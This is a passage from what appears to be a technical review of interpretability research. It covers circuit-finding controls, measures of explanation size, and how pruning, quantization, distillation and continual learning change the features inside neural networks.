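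They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel from double to single and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task. These results, from two hand-picked channels in a four-layer model, show that the translation can work, but not that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

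A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether the functions of individual weights can be described. This is harder than explaining a circuit because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. The paper examined a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable, unlike those in the dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, the zeros alone make 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable, so the figure for nonzero weights is more informative than the figure for all weights.

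### Counting bits, components and proof steps

The number of edges is one measure of an explanation's size. Under a more general standard, minimum description length, the best explanation is the accurate one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Cao and colleagues used a version of this standard to compare masks with probes. A mask takes one bit for each part of the network it can keep or remove. With 72 bits, one for each weight matrix, their subnetworks still identified parts of speech and sentence structure accurately, while the probe's accuracy fell steeply at about 20,000 bits. Both methods also had to train an output classifier, which the 72 bits don't include.

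*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the standard to SAEs by treating an SAE as a code for sending a layer's activations to someone else. For each input, the sender has to say which features are active and how strongly. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, of which 20 are active, and each strength takes 8 bits. Naming one of 16,384 features takes 14 bits, so the description takes 20 × (14 + 8), or 440 bits. A second SAE with about a million features might be sparser, with only 16 active, but naming each takes 20 bits, so its description is longer, at 16 × (20 + 8), or 448 bits.

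A larger SAE often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and the usual sparsity penalty can favor the split even when it makes the explanation no simpler. On MNIST digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the shortest descriptions came from features for sizeable line segments, rather than from features that memorized whole digits or covered tiny fragments. They also require each feature to be understandable on its own, because a very short description can be as unreadable as a compressed file.

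Parameter decomposition describes the network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's weights into components that meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. For example, take a layer that doubles its first input and triples its second. Two ways to split its weight matrix are

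$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four components have rank 1, meaning that each reads one direction and writes to one direction, so they are equally simple by this standard measure. But on the input (1, 0), the first split needs only one component, while the second needs both, whose outputs (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5) add up to the correct (2, 0). If inputs usually contain one feature at a time, the first split is the better description.

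The original method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a method that splits each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces and trains a small function to estimate how much each piece $c$ matters on input $x$, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training runs the network with each piece multiplied by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1, and penalizes both changes in the output and large values of $g_c$. A piece with $g_c = 0$ must therefore be removable partly or completely, in combination with any of the others, which is a stricter requirement than finding one set of removals that works. The new method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately than the original did, but these models are much simpler than a full language model.

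In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure an explanation by how much it shortens a proof. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. A proof's length is the computation needed to check it. The longest proof runs the model on every input. For four numbers from 0 to 63, that means $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Someone who knows that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to can bound each step separately and check far fewer cases.

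It is trivial to prove that accuracy is at least 0%, so Gross and colleagues considered the tightness of each bound as well as the length of its proof. They used 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case at every step, and these allowances add up even if the errors mostly cancel in practice.

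| Approach | What it counts | What the explanation has to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and Edge Pruning | Edges in the circuit | The model's output on chosen prompts |
| Description length for SAEs | Bits needed to record a layer's activations | The activations |
| Parameter decomposition | Components needed per input, and their complexity | The weights, and the output when unneeded components are weakened |
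| Compact proofs | Computation needed to check the proof | A guaranteed level of accuracy |

### When a small, faithful circuit is not the mechanism

All of these approaches assume that a shorter accurate description is more likely to be the right one. That inference is weak if several descriptions are about equally short and accurate. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three GPT-2 tasks, changing only the random starting point. The circuits were almost equally large and faithful, but two typical circuits shared only 50 to 70% of their combined edges. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some edges are vital and others redundant.

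Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network did not single out one explanation either, because several algorithms passed the same causal test and one algorithm could match different parts of the network. Larger models have richer tasks, which might leave fewer ways to fit the data, but they also contain far more possible circuits.

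The choice of replacement values adds to the uncertainty. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed that this choice changes a circuit's score, and Conmy and colleagues' results show that it also changes which circuit the search finds. They scored ACDC by how well it separated the edges of known circuits from other edges, where 1 is perfect separation and about 0.5 is chance. The last two tasks use Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known exactly.

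| Task | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Choosing a larger number | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Choosing a name | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Tracr: proportion of x's in a list | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Tracr: reversing a list | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Neither choice is always best. Corrupted activations stay close to values that the model normally produces, but they hide anything that the clean and corrupted prompts share. Gao and colleagues give the example of code in which a variable is either a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Freezing nodes at their average over all the training text reveals that part. Conmy and colleagues similarly had to scramble the position information in their corrupted Tracr inputs, because ACDC would otherwise have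 discarded every component that depends only on position.

A mask can also build a circuit that the network never used. Suppose four parallel connections have random weights of 0.7, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. Keeping only the first and third gives a total weight of 1, so the masked network copies its input even though its weights were never trained. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found a subnetwork inside a wide 50-layer image network with random weights that matched the ImageNet accuracy of a trained 34-layer network.

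In principle, the choice of edges can hold enough information to memorize the training answers. Specifying which 1,041 of CodeLlama's 3.87 million edges to keep takes about 13,800 bits, while the true-or-false answers to the 3,840 training prompts amount to at most 3,840 bits. Bhaskar and colleagues scored circuits on separate test prompts, which rules out simple memorization, but a mask could still combine parts that the full model uses for something else into a general solution.

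### Controls

The most direct way to check whether a search creates circuits rather than finding them is to run the same search on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. Cao and colleagues did this by replacing BERT's trained weights with random ones, either in its layers alone or in both its layers and its word embeddings. The table gives the subnetworks' scores out of 100.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers | Random layers and embeddings |
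|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Sentence structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organizations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The part-of-speech score of 93.4 is weak evidence that BERT's layers learned something relevant, because random layers do almost as well. The word alone often determines its part of speech, and the output classifier can learn this mapping from the embeddings. The 33-point gap for sentence structure is much stronger evidence.

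Conmy and colleagues ran a similar test on a small language model's ability to continue repeated sequences. Every method came much closer to the original output in the trained network than in one with scrambled weights, so all of them detected something real. But subnetwork probing and a method that ranks components by gradient also partly fit the scrambled network, especially when the replacement values were zeros. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist. Learned masks may be more prone to this error because of the same freedom that lets them find more faithful circuits.

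Circuit-finding methods can also be tested on programs compiled into networks with Tracr, where the mechanism is known. ACDC and Edge Pruning both recovered two such programs perfectly when they replaced removed edges with zeros. ACDC failed on the same programs when it used corrupted activations instead, although these worked better on real language tasks. Success on a compiled program therefore doesn't show which settings to trust on a trained model, where the mechanism is unknown.

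Another control is to remove the circuit and keep everything else. When Gao and colleagues did this in their sparse models, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. A circuit can fail this test if the model has redundant parts that can still do the task without it.

Comparing each edge's effect on the circuit with its effect on the full model reveals such redundancy. In the capped example, removing the one remaining edge destroys the circuit's output but leaves the full model's unchanged. Bhaskar and colleagues made this comparison on four tasks. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges had a small effect on the circuit and none on the model. They suggest that the circuits left out backup components, and advise checking any conclusion drawn from a circuit on the full model.

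Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a stricter standard. It tests what an explanation claims about each component as well as which components it includes. If two activations supposedly mean the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance. If a component is supposedly irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it normally takes should not affect performance either. Freezing the component at its average is a test that is easier to pass. For example, if an excluded component outputs 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, its average is 0. Freezing it there removes a disturbance that is normally present in the network, whereas randomly sampling its usual values keeps the disturbance.

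Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass. Meeting the second condition alone was much harder than keeping performance with average values. The first condition held for some tasks but not others, partly because some channels carry information in their exact strength. The bracket-counting channel, for instance, has different levels for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so a description of only when the channel is active omits information that the next attention head uses.

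## What pruning, quantization and distillation change inside a network

Engineers usually compress a network to reduce the memory and computation it needs, rather than to target a particular behaviour. If the compressed network has fewer parts, it might also be easier to explain. Researchers often study the original network while users run a compressed copy, so it matters whether an explanation of the original still holds for the copy.

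### Deleting neurons, deleting weights and rounding

The five-feature toy layer shows how kinds of compression differ. In the pentagon arrangement, the arrows have these coordinates:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.951 | 0.588 | −0.588 | −0.951 |

Deleting neuron 2 leaves only the first row. Features 2 and 5 then produce the same activation, as do features 3 and 4, so later layers cannot distinguish the features in either pair. If features vary in strength, feature 2 at full strength also produces the same activation as feature 1 at strength 0.309. The deletion makes all five features harder to identify, whereas it would destroy only one if each feature had its own neuron.

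Most of the pruning studied below deletes single weights instead. Removing the three numbers closest to zero in the table (the 0 and both values of 0.309) leaves five arrows that still point in different directions, but arrow 2 moves towards arrow 3, raising their overlap from 0.309 to 0.559. Quantization has a smaller effect here. Rounding every coordinate to evenly spaced 4-bit values turns each arrow by less than 4 degrees.

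### Interpretable units in a pruned image classifier

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether deleting weights makes a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet easier to interpret. They used network dissection, which compares the places where a unit responds most strongly with the pixels that people have labelled as showing some concept, such as a colour, an object or a scene. If $A$ is the set of strongly active pixels and $B$ the set of labelled ones, the unit counts as interpretable when

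$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} > 0.05 .$$

This test is lenient. With 100 active pixels and 100 labelled ones, an overlap of 10 pixels is enough to pass. A polysemantic unit can also pass by matching one concept while responding to several others.

Each round of pruning removed 20% of the remaining weights. To recover accuracy, the researchers then reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again. This step drew on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle had proposed with Michael Carbin. It holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that can match the large network's accuracy when trained alone from the right starting weights.

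Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units in the last group of layers, in three separately trained networks. As pruning removed weights, the number of interpretable units stayed level until only 16.8% of the weights remained. It then declined gradually, starting at about the point where accuracy began to fall. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) similarly reports that pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular, but not its computation.

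The total number of interpretable units can stay stable while individual units change. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept. Labels made for the original network would therefore be right for only about 56% of its interpretable units. Some of this change may come from retraining rather than from removing weights, because the lottery ticket procedure retrains the network from a point near the start of training, which lets it learn new features. Retraining the unpruned network from the same point would help separate the effects of retraining and pruning.

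### The images a pruned network loses

Average accuracy can hide changes too. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ResNet-50s at each level of pruning and compared their predictions on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. They looked for classes whose accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than the average change, and for images on which the most common prediction differed between the compressed and uncompressed groups.

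| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 50% pruning, accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, but 170 classes change significantly. The smallest counts mean little, because the significance test would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes even if compression had no effect. Similarly, using 16-bit weights barely affects accuracy but still changes the answers for 2,019 images, and many of these are probably images on which any two groups of networks might disagree. The counts at 70% and 90% pruning are too large for these effects to explain.

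"Forget" is also a strong word for some of these cases, because many of the answers that pruning altered were doubtful to begin with. Even the uncompressed networks correctly classified only 39.8% of a sample of the images whose classification changed. When 85 people examined a mixture of these images and others whose classification had not changed, they judged the ImageNet label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the first group and 9% of the second. They also found that 44% of the first group, against 9% of the second, required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab.

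The pruned networks were also less accurate on damaged photographs. At 90% pruning, accuracy fell by 40% relative to the unpruned networks on images with one kind of speckled noise, but by only 8% on images with altered brightness. An explanation that researchers check only on clear, typical photographs could therefore seem to hold for the pruned network but fail on the inputs where pruning changed the network's behavior most.

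### Using the original's sparse autoencoder on a pruned copy

For language models, several recent studies ask whether an SAE trained on the original can still read the compressed copy. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the attention and MLP weights in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They used Wanda, a method that deletes the weights with the lowest scores

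$$s_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\lVert x_j\rVert ,$$

where $x_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over a sample of text. Deleting $w_{ij}$ changes one output by $w_{ij}x_j$, so the score is exactly the length of that change over the whole sample.

At layer 12 of Gemma, the original SAE explained 87% of the variation in the pruned model's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), compared with 88% for an SAE trained on the pruned model. For the MLP's output, the figures were 63% and 75%. Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining may be unnecessary. But they ran these comparisons only on the pruned models, so the figures don't show how much pruning reduced the original SAE's performance.

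Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that the compressed model still works. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied a published SAE to Gemma 3 1B after Wanda had removed half the model's weights. The share of variation in the activations that the SAE missed rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, but the pruned model could barely predict text, and its perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a model choosing evenly among 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20.

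Borobia and colleagues also trained separate SAEs on the original and pruned models. They counted a feature as surviving if its direction and one from the other SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When Wanda removed 30% of the weights, 67% of features survived in Gemma 3 1B and 79% in Gemma 2 2B. When pruning removed the smallest 30% of weights instead, 52% and 21% survived. Rarely active features survived best. In Gemma 3 1B, when pruning removed the smallest weights, 76% of the least frequently active fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequently active fifth.

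These survival rates may be too high. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts shared fewer than 4% of their features by this measure. The comparisons between original and pruned models appear to use the same random start for both SAEs, which could make their features match for reasons unrelated to the models. This could inflate the survival rates of rare features most, because they receive the fewest updates in training and may stay closest to their starting values.

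### Features under quantization

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, avoids this problem by applying a single SAE to both versions of a model. A feature survives if its readings before and after compression, on the same tokens, have a correlation above 0.9. If the feature's signal has standard deviation $s$ and compression adds independent noise with standard deviation $n$, the correlation is

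$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+n^2}},$$

which is 0.89 when $s = 2n$ and 0.95 when $s = 3n$. Surviving therefore requires a signal a little more than twice as strong as the noise.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
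| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 8 bits, nearly every feature survives. At 6 bits many don't, but almost all of those keep a correlation of at least 0.5, so rounding has weakened them without destroying them. The survival percentages depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, 80% of the features in Pythia would survive at 6 bits. Duan simulated the simplest kind of rounding, and methods that choose the rounded values more carefully may preserve more features.

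The most striking row is Gemma at 7 bits, where perplexity improves while 19% of features degrade. That improvement is somewhat suspect, because Gemma's perplexity before quantization was 459, or 46 when the test gave it more context, whereas Borobia and colleagues measured 17.7 for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on the same collection of text. The test may suit Gemma badly. Pythia at 7 bits still shows that many features can degrade with little change in perplexity, since it lost 14% of its features while its perplexity rose 2%.

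Pruning and quantization mostly damaged the same features. Duan removed the smallest 16 to 18% of weights, which raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did. Of the features lost under at least one treatment, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma were lost under both. If the losses had been independent, the overlap would have been about 24% and 37%. A feature's highest activation in the original model was the best single predictor of whether it survived. From the lowest quarter of features on this measure to the highest, survival at 6 bits rose from 13% to 96% in Pythia and from 5% to 92% in Gemma, as the signal-to-noise formula would suggest.

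Frequently active features again fared worse than rare ones, this time without separately trained SAEs. This can be consistent with Hooker and colleagues' conclusion that pruning hurts unusual images most. A rare feature can be strong whenever it appears, while an ambiguous image lies close to the boundary between two answers, where slightly blurring several common features can change the network's answer.

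Neither measure of survival shows whether later layers still use the feature. Borobia and colleagues tried to test this by removing features one at a time, and found that features with good and poor matches affected the output almost equally (0.695 and 0.696 in the original Gemma 3). This similarity could be an artefact. To remove each feature, they substituted the SAE's reconstruction without it. If they compared the result with the untouched model, every score also included the SAE's reconstruction error.

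### What a distilled student inherits

Pruning and quantization start from the original network's weights, whereas a distilled student learns mainly from its teacher's outputs and could compute them differently. The best-studied student, DistilGPT-2, has 6 layers where GPT-2 small has 12, and its training began with copies of alternate GPT-2 small layers.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, tested GPT-2 and its distilled student on two tasks with known circuits. Accuracy at completing a year with a later one fell only from 94.0% in GPT-2 to 87.3% in the student. Accuracy at choosing the right name fell from 94.8% to 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. The student tended to prefer the name that appeared twice, and none of its heads performed the function of GPT-2's name-moving heads. Its perplexity on simple stories was 52% higher than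 GPT-2's, which was clear evidence that something had changed but didn't identify which task had failed.

In GPT-2's year circuit, head 1 of layer 9 compares the numbers (counting from 0). The student's closest match is head 1 of layer 4, whose attention patterns have an average correlation of 0.945 with the original's. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student moving the mechanism into its shallower stack. Inheritance is a simpler explanation. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied the same two models on continuing number sequences and matched three pairs of heads by function:

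- head 4 of layer 4 in the teacher with head 4 of layer 2 in the student
- head 11 of layer 7 with head 11 of layer 3
- head 1 of layer 9 with head 1 of layer 4

The head numbers match every time. With 12 heads per layer, that would happen by chance once in 1,728 cases, so the student probably inherited these heads from the copied layers and kept them. But a copied head may not keep its function. GPT-2's layer 9 also contains name-moving heads. If the student's layer 4 began as a copy of layer 9, the student started with those heads too, but they stopped moving names, perhaps because they depend on heads in earlier layers that the student lacks.

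The student also relied more heavily on the heads it kept. Removing the head that finds the next number cut GPT-2's score by 35% and DistilGPT-2's by 78%. On average across all components, removing one did four times as much damage in the student as in the teacher. If the components shared the work evenly, halving their number would by itself only double the average damage. Because the student has fewer backups, ablating one component at a time should give a more accurate picture of it than of its teacher. Haskins and Adams found the same heavier reliance in a 4-billion-parameter student of Llama-3.1-8B.

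To compare models without inspecting every head, they proposed an alignment score,

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(t,s)\in M} S(t,s)\,\big(1-|I_t-I_s|\big),$$

where $M$ is the set of matched teacher and student components, $S$ is how similar their activations are, and $I$ is each component's influence on the task relative to the most influential one in its model. DistilGPT-2 scored 0.918 on choosing a name. Yet the average and the gap that they report imply that the correct name led by 3.16 in GPT-2 and trailed by 0.54 in the student. The score can stay high because most components have little influence in either model. If 95 of 100 perfectly similar pairs don't matter to either model, and the other five are essential to the teacher and useless to the student, the score is still 0.95.

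Distillation can also target the teacher's internal mechanisms directly. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains students to match their teacher's outputs and relevant parts of its circuit. It reports that these students learned mechanisms aligned with their teacher's and outperformed students trained on outputs alone.

### Compression and adversarial robustness

Studies of whether compression makes a network easier to attack seem to disagree, partly because they make different comparisons. Ye and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones. Concurrent adversarial training and pruning preserved robustness in a smaller network. Training a small network from scratch did not achieve both robustness and high accuracy, even with starting weights taken from a large one, so the lottery ticket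 recipe did not work in this setting.

*Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) describes what appear to be the same experiments, on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Robustness fell as compression increased, but a pruned large network was more robust than an unpruned network with a similar number of parameters. According to *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, compression that ignores robustness may reduce it, while methods that take it into account can preserve both robustness and accuracy.

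Deleting weights can make a network less vulnerable to attack, because the effects of many small weights add up when an attacker can change every input by $\varepsilon$. With one weight of 1 and 100 weights of 0.02, the attacker can move a linear score by $3\varepsilon$. Deleting the small weights reduces this to $\varepsilon$, and accuracy drops little if they contributed little to the right answers.

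Other kinds of compressibility can have the opposite effect. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey et al., 2025) argues that some of them create directions to which a network is especially sensitive. Take two layers whose squared weights have the same sum. One passes on changes in 100 directions at their original size, while the other multiplies changes in one direction by 10 and ignores the remaining 99. The second is far easier to compress, but a perturbation along its one direction has ten times the effect. The layer has this sensitivity before compression, so deleting the 99 unused directions doesn't create it. If the layer also amplifies the differences between classes by a factor of 10, the decision boundary is no closer. An attacker gains only when the layer amplifies the perturbation more than those differences.

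## What forgetting changes inside a network

When a network forgets an old task, the drop in performance doesn't show what happened to the features the task relied on. A feature may have changed direction, weakened, or come to overlap more with other features. A layer may also represent a feature as clearly as before but along a new direction, while later layers still read it along the old one. Retraining the later layers can fix this mismatch, but it can't restore a feature that the earlier layer no longer represents.

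### Telling the kinds of loss apart

To test whether a layer still holds information about an old task, researchers usually train a linear probe on the layer's activations with data from that task. If the probe succeeds where the network's output fails, the layer still holds the information, but later layers no longer use it correctly. The control is a probe on a network that never learned the old task.

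Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares a layer's responses to the same inputs before and after training. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two sets differ only by a rotation or a uniform change of scale, so it misses some causes of forgetting.

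| Change in the layer | Effect on unchanged later layers | New probe | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features rotate together | They misread the features | Recovers them | Stays at 1 |
| All features double in strength | Their readings double | Recovers them | Stays at 1 |
| One feature fades | They get a weak reading of it | Recovers it unless noise or other features drown it out | Usually falls |
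| Features crowd together | They confuse the features | Recovers less when features outnumber dimensions | Usually falls |

Researchers can test whether a change in one part of the network caused the forgetting by restoring that part's old weights or activations and checking whether the old performance returns. They can track individual features by training one SAE before the new task and another after it, but two SAEs may learn different features even from the same network. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single set of features, with separate directions for each version of the network.

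### The capacity of a feature

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use a measure from earlier work on superposition to describe how cleanly a layer represents a feature. If $\phi_i$ is feature $i$'s arrow, its capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2},$$

where the sum covers all features, including $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1.

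In the pentagon, the squared overlaps of one arrow with all five add up to 1 + 2(0.309²) + 2(0.809²), or 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5, or 0.40. Suppose a new task adds a sixth feature and the arrows respace themselves at 60 degrees. The sum rises to 3 and each capacity falls to 0.33. The new task erases none of the old features, since every old arrow still has length 1, but it weakens them by raising the false reading each causes in its neighbours from 0.309 to 0.5.

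Later layers that still read along the old arrows do worse. If the new feature goes between features 3 and 4, arrow 3 turns by 24 degrees. A layer that reads along the old arrow 3 still gets 0.914 instead of 1 for feature 3, but the new feature lies only 36 degrees from that old arrow and causes a false reading of 0.809. Reading along the new arrow 3 cuts the false reading to 0.5.

Fading also lowers a feature's capacity when it overlaps with other features. Halving the length of arrow 1 in the original pentagon cuts its capacity from 0.40 to 0.14 and slightly raises the capacity of the other arrows. A feature at right angles to the rest keeps a capacity of 1 until it vanishes, so its fading can't be detected from capacity alone.

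A linear reader can recover a feature perfectly even if the feature is not at right angles to all others, provided the layer has enough dimensions. Masip and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that a perfect linear reading requires right angles. With only two features, at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the reader (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for the first and 0 for the second, although the first has a capacity of 0.74. This reader is longer than (1, 0), so it amplifies random noise by a quarter. Low capacity implies an unavoidable loss only when there are more features than dimensions, as in the pentagon.

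### How a new task moves old features

To work out when such changes happen, Masip and colleagues use a toy network in which each task has its own readout $w$. The output is $\hat y = w^\top\sum_i f_i\phi_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the input. Training on a new task with squared error changes each arrow, on average, by

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j\gamma_j\Sigma_{ij}-\beta_i\Big)w .$$

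Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma_j = w\cdot\phi_j$ is how strongly the new readout responds to feature $j$, $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the average of $f_if_j$ over the new data, and $\beta_i$ is the average of $f_i$ times the right answer $y$. The bracket is the average of $(\hat y-y)f_i$, the output's error weighted by the strength of feature $i$. A feature that never occurs in the new task therefore doesn't change, unless weight decay shrinks it.

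A feature that occurs but is useless for the new task is at greater risk. Suppose its arrow is (1, 0), the new readout is (0.6, 0.8), and the right output is 0 whenever the feature appears alone at strength 1. The output is 0.6, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves the arrow to (0.64, −0.48). The new readout now gives 0, but the arrow has turned by 37 degrees and shrunk to 0.8, and the old task's readout gives only 0.64. More readouts leave fewer directions in which an old feature is safe. If the new task had a second readout at (0.8, −0.6) that should also give 0, the same step would shrink the arrow to zero.

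Masip and colleagues tested this with 80 features in 20 dimensions. The network learned five tasks in sequence, each with five readouts, and each feature was absent from 90% of inputs. They varied how much the tasks' features overlapped and whether a shared feature kept its role. The table gives the average share of performance lost on earlier tasks, with the original readouts and with newly trained probes.

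| Features shared between tasks | Role in the new task | Lost, original readouts | Lost, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | About 0 | |
| Half | None | 26% | 12% |
| All | Opposite | 33% | 16% |
| All | None | 36% | |
| All | Same | 21% | About 0 |

A new probe removes more than half of the apparent forgetting in the second row and nearly all of it in the last. The new tasks had made the features about 44% stronger, which made the old readouts inaccurate. CKA stayed high, as expected when features keep their directions, so it did not reveal the loss.

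A feature's strength is a poor guide to how well it has survived. When the tasks gave features opposite roles, the features also grew about 44% stronger, yet the new probes lost 16%. Masip and colleagues attribute the loss to a rearrangement of the features. An old task might add one feature and subtract another, which is easy if their arrows point in opposite directions. If a new task turns the arrows towards each other, the old calculation becomes harder even though both arrows are longer.

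Adding layers before the readout made forgetting worse, and even tasks with no features in common began to interfere. This seriously limits the guarantee that unused features don't move, because the proof treats each feature's vector as a separate set of parameters. In a deeper network, as in real ones, every feature passes through the same later weights, so changing those weights for one feature moves the others.

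### Whether overlapping features are forgotten more

In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) followed individual features in a network whose weights are shared. A fixed random network turned 50 known features into signals of 2,000 numbers. A trainable encoder then compressed these into a layer with nine dimensions in one version and five in another, and a classifier chose among 25 classes. Each task used its own set of features. Training also included replay of stored examples from earlier tasks, so the study measures the forgetting that remains despite replay.

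To find a feature's arrow $w_i$, the researchers fed the encoder a signal containing only that feature. They defined its strength $R_i$ as the arrow's length and its superposition as

$$S_i = \sum_{j\ne i}\Big(w_j\cdot\frac{w_i}{R_i}\Big)^2 .$$

The researchers defined retention as the rate at which $R_i$ changed over time, and fitted an equation that predicts it from strength, superposition and the time since the feature first appeared.

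Features lost the most strength when they were both weak and heavily overlapped with others. Strong features kept their strength even with a lot of overlap, so superposition alone did not predict forgetting. Recently learned features were more vulnerable than older ones at the same strength and overlap. Superposition dipped when a new task began, then resumed a gradual rise.

These two quantities are closely related to capacity. Substituting them into the earlier formula gives

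$$C_i = \frac{R_i^2}{R_i^2+S_i} .$$

For a pentagon feature, $R=1$ and $S=1.5$, which gives 0.40 again. The most vulnerable features in the study, those with low $R$ and high $S$, were therefore the ones with the least capacity. Capacity may predict vulnerability better than overlap does, although Wasilewski and colleagues did not test capacity as a predictor.

Wasilewski and colleagues found that features appearing in fewer inputs overlapped more, but the network spread the tasks built from them over more directions, so rarer features did not necessarily lead to more forgetting. They measured this spread by applying the entropy formula for effective features to the singular values of each task's activations, which show how much the activations vary along different directions.

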